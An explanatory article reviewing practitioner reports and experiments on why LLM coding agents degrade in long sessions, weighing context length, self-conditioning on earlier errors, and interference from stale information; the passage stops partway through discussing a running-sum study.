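# Why LLM agents get worse in long sessions: context-window pressure and implicit priming

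## The belief that agents get worse in long sessions, and two explanations for it

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly computing a likely next word from the words so far and adding it. An LLM agent is an LLM with tools that let it read files, run commands or search the web, and it can work through a task on its own over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and repair software, are well-known examples. People now let agents like these run for hours, and many report that the work gets worse over time. They say the agent loses track of earlier decisions, retries fixes that have already failed, and makes mistakes it did not make at the start.

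Most people who say agents get worse in long sessions blame the length of the text the model has to read, which grows with everything the agent does. A competing explanation is that the model imitates that text, so errors, clumsy habits or a running quarrel with the user lead it to produce more of the same, even when the text is short. Shortening the history fixes the problem if length is the cause. If imitation is the cause, shortening works only if it removes the bad material, which a summary can easily carry over.

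### How a session works

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as an LLM that uses tools in a loop on its own. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this loop works in OpenAI's agent. The software combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model as a prompt, encoded as tokens (integers that represent words or pieces of words). The model then produces either a closing message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the request and its result to the end of the prompt, and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message instead of a request. If the user replies, the software adds the reply to the end of the prompt and the loop starts again.

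The model keeps nothing between calls, so Codex sends the whole history every time. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets OpenAI's servers reuse earlier computation. The history includes the model's own reasoning and tool requests, so by the eightieth step its input contains seventy-nine of its earlier actions, interspersed with their results.

A session is one continuous run of this kind, in which each new step comes out of the accumulated history. A step is one action or operation. A turn is one call to the model and may contain several steps. (Bolin uses "turn" more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the agent's closing reply, which can take hundreds of tool calls.)

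A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, including the tokens it produces. The context is whatever is in the window at a given moment. The harness is the software around the model, which runs the tools, stores the history and controls what goes into the context. Dietert's slides *Slop is a Skill Issue* describe it as everything that is not the model. When the history nears the limit, most harnesses use compaction, which replaces the history with a summary so that the session can continue. Codex users once had to trigger this by hand, but Codex now does it automatically above a set number of tokens. Anthropic says that in Claude Code the model summarises its message history, keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs, drops redundant tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Compaction that cuts too much can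 lose a detail whose importance only becomes clear later.

A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, don't change during a session. So if the output gets worse, the cause must be in the context or the task. The dispute is largely about which property of the context is responsible.

### What people report

In *AI Agent Memory Degradation*, the software developer Blake Crosley (2026) grouped his observations of 30 runs with Claude in January and February 2026 by elapsed time. For the first 30 minutes, the agent made precise edits across several files and got its cross-references right. Between 30 and 60 minutes, it occasionally missed an import, which was still easy to fix. Between 60 and 90 minutes, it focused on single files and lost track of the architecture. After 90 minutes, it repeated itself and contradicted earlier decisions. Crosley says the pattern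 held for refactoring, test writing and documentation, and was worst when the work depended on many files at once.

Crosley attributed this to context-window pressure. His remedy was the "Ralph loop", a script that starts a fresh copy of Claude for each piece of work and passes on the project's state in files. Later on the same page, he calls the problem more structural than window size, citing a study of many-turn conversations by researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce. He describes the 30 runs as iterations of the Ralph loop but also says he built the loop in response to the pattern, so it is hard to tell which runs were single long sessions.

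His figures also don't fit well with his leading example, in which the harness compacted away a map of which module depended on which, and by minute 75 the agent had written a circular import that crashed the program. He places the general drop in quality at 60 to 70% of a 200,000-token window, or 120,000 to 140,000 tokens, but in his longest runs compaction began only near 180,000. If both figures are right, the decline usually began before the harness had discarded anything, so compaction may explain that crash but is a poor explanation for the results in the table.

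Other practitioners count in tokens instead of minutes. In the conference talk *No Vibes Allowed*, Dex Horthy (2025) popularised the term "dumb zone" for the part of the context window in which an agent's work deteriorates. Using Claude Code as his example, with about 168,000 usable tokens, he put the start of diminishing returns at around 40% (about 67,000 tokens), but added that it depends on the task.

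The estimate has since become a round number. *Don't trust large context windows*, a post on garrit.xyz, puts the border between the smart zone and the dumb zone at about 100,000 tokens, however large the advertised window. One source of that number is an arithmetic error. In *Long-Context Isn't the Answer*, a post for Horthy's company HumanLayer, Kyle (2026) writes that the company's product used to warn users at around 40% of a 168,000-token window, which "came out to about 100k tokens". The correct figure is about 67,000. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a million-token window, HumanLayer set its warning for long-context models at a fixed 100,000 tokens.

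Others also disagree about where the threshold is. Pocock, in *Smart zone*, puts it at 125,000 to 150,000 tokens on frontier models and notes that people debate this. A Hacker News commenter, kelnos (2026), routinely takes Anthropic's Opus past 500,000 tokens and has seen trouble only at around 900,000. Another commenter in the thread finds that hard to believe, reports basic recall mistakes from Opus below 100,000, and puts the threshold at 60,000. The two commenters' figures differ by a factor of fifteen, though both use the same family of models. If a particular number of tokens were enough to make output worse, we would expect closer agreement. Perhaps the threshold depends heavily on what the tokens are, or these people mean different things by "worse".

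Kyle also writes that he and his colleagues found the million-token Opus 4.6 less precise than its predecessor even when the context was short, and that they went back to Opus 4.5. So a developer can see the symptoms of a long session (ignored documents, misunderstood instructions) in a short one.

A similar observation led to *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a well-known study whose title has become the common name for worse performance on longer inputs. It was published by Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software for AI applications. One of the researchers has described how the study began. The researcher was running SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in software projects, and was reading the agents' traces for a different purpose. The researcher noticed that the agents made nonsensical choices as they got further along, such as repeating the same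 mistake several times or losing critical information from earlier in the run. The team then tested input length directly and found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, became less reliable as the input grew.

That was reasonable to test. But a model that copies its own history would also be expected to repeat the same mistake several times, so the traces alone could not show the researcher which explanation applied.

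### What the reports leave out

None of these practitioners held the difficulty of the work constant. In a software project the easy parts tend to get done first, and by the second hour the code is larger and a new change can break more of it. Difficulty also affects how long a session lasts. A simple fix ends in ten minutes, so three-hour sessions are mostly spent on hard problems. Chroma's researchers designed their tests to keep the task equally hard as the input grew, because in ordinary work difficulty and input length rise together.

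The reports also lack a fixed measure of quality. Crosley describes four bands but gives no count of errors per band and no rule for deciding when an agent has "tunnel vision". The others offer only a feeling about when the model turns sloppy. Horthy touches on the reason in *Dex Horthy on Agents and Context Engineering* (Huber and Horthy, 2025) when he remarks in passing that almost nobody in the field has a large, mature set of their own test cases. Without one, a developer who has heard of the dumb zone will probably notice the mistakes inside it and dismiss the earlier ones.

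Minutes, tokens, turns and accumulated mistakes all increase together in an ordinary session, so even with a good measure of quality, a plot of quality against any one of them would slope downwards, whichever was responsible. So many people describe repetition and contradiction late in a session that there is probably a real problem, but their reports aren't enough to identify the cause.

### Context pressure, implicit priming and interference

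Context pressure is the explanation that output worsens because the context holds more tokens, whatever those tokens say. (Kyle uses the same phrase for something else, the hurry to finish before the window fills up.)

Anthropic bases its argument on how the models work. Current LLMs are transformers, in which every token can draw on every other token through a mechanism called attention. A context of $n$ tokens therefore has $n^2$ pairwise relations, or 100 million at 10,000 tokens and 10 billion at 100,000. Anthropic's engineers describe an "attention budget" that each new token depletes. They add that training data contains more short texts than long ones, which gives models less practice at connecting distant passages, and that the usual technique for extending a model to longer inputs makes it somewhat less precise about each token's position. Horthy also appeals to quadratic attention.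 However, the number of pairs mainly affects how much computation is needed, and only measurement can show whether accuracy suffers and by how much. Anthropic also expects performance to decline gradually rather than drop suddenly, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold at 100,000 tokens.

Implicit priming is the explanation that the content and manner of a session's history, above all the model's own earlier output, shift what the model produces next without anyone instructing it to change. The phrase is a working label for effects that people have described under several names. An LLM continues a text in a way that fits, and if the assistant has failed five times in that text, a sixth failure fits well. Engineers use the same tendency when they put worked examples into a prompt, a practice that Anthropic strongly recommends. A session's history is also a series of worked examples,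 but nobody selected them for quality.

Horthy gives a version of this in the same talk that spread the idea of the dumb zone. Suppose an agent does something wrong, the user shouts at it, and this happens again. The most likely continuation, he says, is another mistake for the user to shout about. He calls this the "trajectory" of the conversation. He introduces the dumb zone less than a minute later but doesn't contrast the two explanations. For most practical purposes he doesn't need to, because his advice in both cases is to start afresh.

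A post on the blog tianpan.co (2026) describes the same idea under the name "self-referential behavioral anchoring", with a milder example in which one long-winded answer at turn 15 makes later answers long-winded too. Priming in this sense covers style and habit as well as error. *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026), a note by a team that ran about a dozen long-lived agents for months, extends the idea beyond a single session. Each agent read a file at the start of a run and updated it at the end, and the team calls such a file "self-priming". The form that researchers have measured most directly is a narrower one they call self-conditioning, in which errors in a model's history make further errors more likely.

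A third effect, interference, is easy to confuse with both. It is the loss that occurs when stale or rival statements compete with the one needed now. Suppose an agent reads a configuration file at step 5, changes it at step 20 and needs a value from it at step 60. Both versions remain in the history, and the agent may use the wrong one. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, describes a similar case in which a simple bug fix grew. Logs, test failures and earlier attempts piled up until the agent went back to approaches that had already failed, although the information it needed was still there. Interference tends to increase as a session goes on, which makes it look like context pressure, but a thousand tokens of harmless text would not cause it. It also differs from priming, because the model can pick the wrong fact from among several without copying any pattern.

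Thoughtworks calls the problem context rot, a term it defines to cover contexts that grow as well as contexts that become noisy or less relevant. That definition may be good enough for someone who only wants to get an agent working again, but it combines causes that an experiment has to separate. Horthy ranks incorrect information as the worst problem a context can have, followed by missing information and then too much information. This order is surprising, since he popularized the idea of the dumb zone.

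These can all operate at once, and the post on tianpan.co argues that they reinforce each other. Tool output pushes the original instructions further back in the context, and the agent starts using its own recent replies, instead of those instructions, as the standard for what comes next.

### The baseline that both explanations must beat

Long tasks would fail more often than short ones even if agents never got worse. If an agent has the same probability $p$ of getting each step right, the steps are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the task, then the chance of getting through $t$ steps is $p^t$. With $p = 0.99$, that chance is 0.61 after 50 steps, just under 0.50 after 69, and 0.37 after 100.

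This arithmetic partly reproduces Crosley's table. If an agent completes one step a minute at 99% accuracy and never repairs anything, the chance that its work is still free of flaws is 74% after half an hour, 55% after an hour and 40% after an hour and a half. A developer who checks at those times will see the session getting worse, although the ninetieth step was no more likely to go wrong than the first. The decline will look steeper if an early flaw makes later work harder, as a badly designed module would.

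Small differences in $p$ matter a lot. At 0.95, the chance of success drops below one half at step 14, and at 0.999 it takes until step 693. Assuming that every error is fatal is too harsh for real agents, which run tests and fix some of their errors. These repairs slow the decline in whole-task success but don't stop it. If the agent in the example repaired half of its errors before they did harm, its effective accuracy would be 0.995, and its chance of success would drop below one half at step 139 instead of step 69.

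So a falling success rate on longer tasks is not evidence for either explanation. We would need to see single-step accuracy fall as the session goes on, on steps of equal difficulty. Under the baseline, this accuracy stays constant. If context pressure is at work, accuracy falls as tokens accumulate, even in a session without mistakes. If the model is copying its errors, accuracy falls after mistakes and stays constant in a session without them.

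All-or-nothing scores cannot detect self-conditioning, even over many long tasks. If success requires getting every step right, the task has failed at the first error, so the success rate depends only on how well the model performs while its history is still clean. Two models that are equally accurate before their first mistake will have the same success rate, even if one gets every later step wrong and the other is unaffected. To detect self-conditioning, an experimenter has to keep scoring steps after the first error or put errors into the history on purpose.

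### What each explanation predicts

Three interventions help distinguish between the explanations. An experimenter can add neutral filler, which is text that lengthens the history but neither helps with the task nor competes with what the task needs. She can replace the model's past errors with correct outputs while keeping the history the same length. Or she can restart the session with a fresh context and a short handover.

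Nearly all the practitioners recommend restarting, but it's the least informative of the three interventions. It shortens the history and may also remove the errors and stale statements, so a developer whose agent recovers after a restart learns little about why. Filler and healing each change only one thing. The table gives the expected effect on the accuracy of the next step, for tasks of equal difficulty, if the cause on the left were the only one.

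| Cause | Neutral filler added | Errors healed at equal length | Session restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate (baseline) | No change | No change | No change; flaws already in the files remain |
| Context pressure | Falls | No change | Recovers, as long as the new context is short |
| Implicit priming | Little or no change | Recovers, as far as errors were what the model copied | Recovers, unless the handover or inherited files carry over the old errors and manner |
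| Interference | Little or no change | Recovers only where the errors were themselves the rival statements | Recovers, if the stale statements stay behind |

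## Experiments that change only the length of the input

Adding neutral filler is the most direct test of context pressure, but truly neutral text is hard to find. Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from their choice of filler.

### Chroma's needles and haystacks

Many length tests are versions of the "needle in a haystack" test. The experimenter places one sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. Models had scored almost perfectly on this test, but in the usual version the question and the needle share the same words, so a model can answer by matching them. *Context Rot*, a report from Chroma, used eight needles for each question, some close to its wording and some further away, and tested them at eight input lengths and eleven positions. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster for needles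 that resembled the question less. The better models handled all of these needles when the input was short, so the questions themselves were not too hard.

The haystack contained text related to the question, though. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and its haystack was Paul Graham's essays, in which writing advice is a common theme. The researchers wrote the needles to blend in and checked that no other passage answered the question. But a longer haystack still has more passages about writing, so it has more near misses as well as more tokens. When a needle closely matched its question, models generally did well at every length.

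Other parts of the same report show that content also affects accuracy when length stays the same. Adding one sentence that nearly answers the question (for example, a professor's advice when the question asks for a classmate's) lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. The drop was larger in longer inputs. Shuffling the haystack's sentences improved accuracy for all 18 models. Shuffling keeps the same words and practically the same number of tokens, so length can't explain the improvement.

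In Chroma's two remaining tasks, even more changed along with the length. In one, models answered 306 questions using either chat histories of about 113,000 tokens or extracts of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant parts. All the models did much better with the extracts, but the extracts also removed the need to search for the relevant parts and left out some misleading passages. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer when unsure.

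In the other task, models had to copy out as many as 10,000 words, all the same except for one. They got worse as the string grew. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B stopped copying the word "golden" and wrote repeatedly that it needed a break and might go to the beach. The output in this task grows along with the input, and a model reads its own output as it writes, so one slip can lead to more. The task can't separate this kind of priming from the effect of length.

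The position of the needle made no notable difference in Chroma's test. However, "Lost in the Middle" (Liu et al., 2023), an older and better-known paper, found that models used information at the start or end of a long input more reliably than information in between. An agent with this pattern would use the user's first instructions more reliably than decisions made halfway through the session. The effect of position probably depends on the task, since models in Chroma's copying task placed the odd word best when it came early.

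### Filler that the model cannot see

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the need to search the input. They split short problems into evidence and question, put the evidence at the start, and inserted filler between the two. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They also invented a task that required adding up three variables from a list of fifty.

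In separate runs, the model had to recite the evidence and the question word for word. When essays brought the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, so it could still find them, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. On the adding task, its accuracy fell by more than half within 7,000 tokens.

Essays might distract a model even when it can find what it needs, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace. At 30,000 spaces, Llama and the other small model, Mistral-7B, still did at least 7% worse on every task. To test whether the distance between evidence and question caused the drop, they moved the whitespace in front of both, so that the evidence was right next to the question. Performance still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

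In a transformer, an attention mask can stop tokens from drawing on certain other tokens. Du and colleagues then used one to hide every filler token but left the position numbers unchanged, so the model could use only the evidence and the question, which were up to 30,000 positions apart. Llama's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 41.7% on MMLU and from 57.3% to 7.3% on HumanEval. The smallest drop at that length was 7.9 points, for Mistral on HumanEval. This is the strongest case for context pressure, because length seems to be the only remaining explanation.

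Larger commercial models did better, although the team could test them only with whitespace. At 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. Claude lost 67.6 points on MMLU, which would leave it at about 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It had probably stopped answering in the expected form. The Claude figures deserve little weight, also because two other Claude rows, on different tasks, are identical to the decimal, which looks like a copying error.

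The team also tested a remedy in which the model recited the evidence and then solved the problem in a fresh, short prompt. When the original prompt contained about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method is useful, but like any restart, it removes the distracting text as well as the length.

### The same filler, left visible

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (a different Liu), added a control to the masking experiment, which was to leave the same filler in plain view. The task was to retrieve a number. Somewhere in the context is a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and at the end comes a question about the river's code. Liu compared four conditions:

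- **Short:** nothing surrounds the evidence.
- **Neutral:** random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence fill the context.
- **Competing:** the filler consists of sentences in the same form as the evidence, about codes for things drawn at random from 51 nouns. Some of them therefore give a different code for the river.
- **Masked:** the filler is there but an attention mask hides it, and the position numbers run on as in Du and colleagues' experiment.

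On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy with neutral filler stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With competing sentences, it was between 0.11 and 0.21. Three of the other four models also did well with neutral filler, although Liu tested them only up to 4,000 tokens. On the fourth, OLMo-2-1B, accuracy fell to 0.91 at about 2,000 tokens.

At 32,000 tokens, masking the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. If masking measured the effect of length, visible filler should have done at least as much harm, since it adds the same length and can also distract the model. Liu attributes the drop to the long empty gap that masking leaves in the position numbers, which never occurs in training. Du and colleagues' most striking result may therefore reflect the unusual input rather than its length.

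Their case still has some support, because Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU and got similar losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Liu tested visible neutral text on MMLU only up to 4,096 tokens and only on Qwen2.5-1.5B, so there is no comparable result for it. At 4,096 tokens, that model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with whitespace. Whitespace had not caused such a large drop at 2,048 tokens.

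Whitespace also matters for Du and colleagues' other control, which put the evidence beside the question. That test had no gap in the positions, so Liu's objection to masking doesn't apply to it. But thousands of spaces in a row are also unusual input, and if they do more harm than ordinary text of the same length, they aren't neutral filler either. We still lack a test of reasoning on these same small models with 30,000 tokens of dull, visible, ordinary text.

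Liu's competing condition has its own weakness. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7310, even a perfect reader would have to guess which is right. At 32,000 tokens, there were about 50 conflicting codes for the queried noun on average. The drop to 0.11–0.21 is therefore largely due to the question becoming unanswerable.

The shorter contexts are more informative. With exactly one conflicting sentence at 2,048 tokens, a model that split its confidence evenly between the two codes would give the correct one a probability of 50%. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave it about 25% on average (a geometric mean, converted from Liu's logarithmic measure), perhaps because it was often overconfident in the wrong code. Sentences in the same format about other nouns did little damage. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens without any conflict, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00.

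### How rivals take attention from the evidence

Liu explains the results by competition for attention. A transformer has many attention heads, small units that each decide how much to draw on every earlier token. A head gives each token a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%. The formula for this, softmax, gives the evidence the share

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

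where $s^*$ is the score of the evidence and the $s_j$ are the scores of all the other tokens. Because the scores are exponents, a token that scores a few points lower counts for very little.

In an invented example, one evidence token scores 8 and 32,000 neutral tokens each score −4. The evidence contributes $e^8 \approx 2981$ to the total. Each neutral token contributes only about 0.018, so together they contribute about 586, and the evidence keeps 84% of the attention. Adding one rival token that also scores 8 cuts the evidence's share to 46%, a larger drop than all 32,000 neutral tokens caused. With five such rivals, the share is 16%.

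The example somewhat understates the effect of length, because it assumes a gap of 12 points between evidence and filler. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured the gap in the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that do most of the retrieving. It was about 7 to 10 points for filler such as "The grass is green", and 2 to 3 points for passages on the same topic as the question. With a gap of 10 in the invented example, the neutral tokens alone would cut the evidence's share of attention to 41%. Even with a gap of 12, ten times as much filler would cut it to 34%. However, evidence usually consists of several tokens, and ten of them would together keep 87% with a gap of 10. So neutral text can dilute attention through quantity alone, and how much it takes depends on how clearly the evidence stands out.

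Liu also measured the evidence's share, $a^*$, directly over 126,473 trials. The logarithm of $1/a^*$ explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how much the models lost, while the logarithm of length explained 2 to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B did almost as well as in the short context until the share fell to about 35%, and then got worse quickly. If larger models have a similar threshold, they would reach it at very different token counts depending on what the tokens are, which might be why developers can't agree on where the dumb zone starts. However, Liu did not manipulate the shares. In contexts without a conflicting code, the losses were small and the shares explained only 2 to 10% of them.

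### Rivals that contain no answer

Gao and colleagues avoided the problem of the unanswerable question. Their distractors were Wikipedia passages that a search engine returned for the question, excluding any that contained the answer. They kept the input at 128,000 tokens, included one passage that contained the answer, and varied the mix of distractors and weaker filler in the rest.

The first 10% of topical distractors usually caused far more than a tenth of the total drop in accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, they caused 58% of it. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-8B and in a model ten times as large, Qwen3-Next-80B. This is expected from softmax. At the average measured gap in attention scores, each topical token gets about 340 times as much weight as a filler token, so even a small minority of topical tokens takes nearly all of the attention that goes to distractors.

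The same paper contains good evidence that length matters. Gao and colleagues began with 131,000 tokens and removed text in steps, only rivals in one series and only random Wikipedia passages in the other. As the input shrank to 47,000 tokens, performance improved by about the same amount in both series. Rivals mattered only at the end, when the first series had almost none left.

The second series is hard to explain with the softmax account. Its context always contained about 26,000 competing tokens, and if those already received most of the attention, removing random passages should have had very little effect. Either random passages compete for attention more than the filler sentence does, or length also does harm in some way that the softmax account doesn't cover.

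*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller experiment that replaced strong rivals with weaker ones without changing the length. Each context had 20 short passages, about 1,500 tokens in total. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, gave exactly the right answer 52.5% of the time when it had only the correct passage, and 24.5% when it also had 19 strong rivals. Replacing 15 of the rivals with weaker passages raised this to 30.5%. Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered 4.5 of the 29.5 points it had lost, a gain that could be due to chance. These recoveries look small if rivals are the main problem, but four strong rivals remained, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that four could be enough to cause most of the loss.

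### Reasoning after irrelevant text

Retrieval is a small part of what agents do. They also have to reason, and the evidence for context pressure is better there. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before each of a set of unrelated problems from IMOAnswerBench, which has 400 olympiad-level mathematics questions. They tested recent models that reason at length before answering.

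| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

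All five models reasoned less and got fewer problems right. The researchers found no sign of confusion in the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-32B, which dismissed the Shakespeare as irrelevant and moved on. Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner than usual, but the reasoning after that, where a model checks its work, was 36% shorter.

In a follow-up experiment, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was nearly complete, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had Qwen3-32B continue from that point with different amounts of Shakespeare in front. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no Shakespeare, 26% with 128 tokens of it, and 46% with 16,000 tokens. The reasoning up to the cut was identical, so the difference must come from the text in front. Shakespeare doesn't suggest a different answer to an algebra problem, so this result is close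 to what context pressure predicts.

The amount of text doesn't fully explain the results here either. In another condition, the model had already answered an unrelated problem in the same conversation. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash used 12,927 reasoning tokens on a question alone, 10,922 after Shakespeare, and only 3,334 after an earlier question and its answer, though that exchange was presumably much shorter than the Shakespeare. Perhaps the model imitates an earlier answer that shows little working, which would be priming. Gemini's accuracy barely changed (89.6% alone, 88.7% after the exchange), so less reasoning doesn't always make answers worse. It seems to do more harm on the hard mathematics problems. In repeated runs with Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, the losses after Shakespeare were concentrated on the medium and hard problems.

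The kind of padding matters in other tasks too. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) describes a control with four kinds of irrelevant padding, placed before or after the question. Added length did not always hurt performance, but some models did much worse when the padding was English text.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones people run as agents. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026), a preprint from a small company, instead tested four commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The main test was BABILong, which scatters simple facts about who went where and who picked up what through the text of old books. Arjmandi removed filler rather than adding it, cutting the input to a quarter of its length while keeping every fact.

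This helped the weaker models. Haiku's score rose from 0.20 to 0.28 and Sonnet's from 0.33 to 0.43. Opus (0.73) and GPT-5.5 (0.93 to 0.95) hardly changed. Arjmandi says that both were already at their ceiling, which is plausible for GPT-5.5 but not for Opus. With 32,000 tokens of filler, Opus correctly answered 95 to 100% of the questions that need one fact. On questions that need two, it scored 90% without filler and only 35 to 40% with 32,000 tokens. Cutting the filler to a quarter of that length didn't restore the score, so perhaps the first few thousand tokens cause most of the drop.

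The test used only 20 questions of each kind at each length. Opus also had at most 256 tokens for its answer, while GPT-5.5 had 2,048 for its reasoning and answer together. Opus might do better with more tokens for reasoning. Still, like the small models, it can find a single statement in a lot of irrelevant text but has more trouble combining two.

Arjmandi also tried cutting out the middle of the text regardless of its content. At a quarter of the original length, Opus lost 0.43 and GPT-5.5 lost 0.61, because at least one fact was missing in 99% of cases. For these two models, shortening the context barely helped when it kept the facts and greatly hurt performance when it removed any of them. A harness that trims old history by position alone risks removing facts the model needs.

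### What accumulates in a session

For retrieval, then, length alone is a weaker explanation than most developers assume. For reasoning, the question is still open, and Rodionov and colleagues' results are a good reason not to dismiss context pressure. (Padding can also change whether an agent carries out a task or refuses it, which is a different kind of effect.)

Unlike random numbers or Shakespeare, an agent's history accumulates old file versions, dropped plans and failed attempts, which are rivals in Liu's sense. A warning at 100,000 tokens can therefore be useful even if the token count isn't the cause, because a session that long usually contains many stale statements.

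Token count would be a crude warning, however. An agent that reads a hundred different files once each may use as many tokens as one that rewrites the same file forty times, but the second agent's context contains far more outdated statements about the file it is working on. If interference is the main problem, the second agent should do much worse at the same length.

Unlike Liu's secret codes, most of these conflicts have a right answer, because the latest version of a file is the valid one. A model could find it by keeping track of order, but models have trouble doing this, according to Liu's summary of a 2025 study by Wang and Sun. When an item's value is updated repeatedly, the earlier values interfere with the latest, and accuracy falls towards zero in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates. Going from one update to ten therefore lowers accuracy as much as going from ten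 to a hundred, so an agent could run into trouble early in a session, long before its context window is full.

The model wrote almost none of the text that these researchers added to the input. In an agent session, much of the input is the model's own earlier output, including its mistakes, and experiments with padding can't show what effect those mistakes have.

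## A running-sum test with edited histories

To measure how a model's own mistakes affect its later work, an experimenter has to vary the mistakes while keeping the history the same length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) does this by having models keep a running total, a much simpler task than anything people give to agents.

### The task

The model first receives a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the total so far and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

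An agent can fail at a long task because it planned badly, lacked some knowledge, or slipped while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only the slips, which they call failures of execution, so they supplied the plan (the words, in order) and the knowledge (the dictionary). This also keeps the difficulty nearly constant, which was not possible in the practitioners' reports. Turn 100 requires one look-up and one addition, just like turn 1, although the total has usually grown into the hundreds by then.

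One mistake makes every later total wrong, even if the model makes no others. The researchers therefore counted a reply as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. They call this turn accuracy, and it lets them keep measuring performance after the first error.

They began with ordinary runs of two model families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), and told the models to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. The baseline could explain that result, since a constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would produce it. But accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on, whereas the baseline assumes it stays constant.

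The models were almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. When they had to add given numbers to their own running total, accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. So the difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else.

### Two histories of the same length

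Turn accuracy could fall because the history gets longer or because it contains more errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with prepared ones that had the same format and a chosen share of errors. They then measured accuracy at a fixed later turn. A history with no errors is called a healed history.

The table shows a short example with values from the paper's sample prompt and invented errors. The example assumes that a wrong total carries forward, as it would in an ordinary run.

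| Turn | Word | Value | Healed history | History with errors in 2 of 5 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 61 (should be 57) |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | −3 |
| 4 | cable | −32 | −39 | −25 (should be −35) |
| 5 | brain | −45 | −84 | −70 |
| 6 | blind | 68 | correct reply: −16 | correct reply: −2 |

With either history, the model has to add 68 to the last total at turn 6. Both histories contain the same words, the same number of replies and almost the same number of tokens. If the model does worse with the second history, length can't be the reason.

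Let $A_1$ be the accuracy at turn 1, and $A_{100}(e)$ the accuracy at turn 100 when a share $e$ of the earlier replies is wrong. The total loss then splits into two parts:

$$A_1 - A_{100}(e) = \underbrace{A_1 - A_{100}(0)}_{\text{length effect}} + \underbrace{A_{100}(0) - A_{100}(e)}_{\text{self-conditioning}}$$

Suppose a model scores 98% at turn 1, 90% at turn 100 with a healed history, and 60% at turn 100 when half the earlier replies are wrong. It has lost 8 points to length and another 30 to the errors.

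### Both effects appear, but size removes only one

Sinha and colleagues found both effects in the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a healed history, and it fell further as they added errors.

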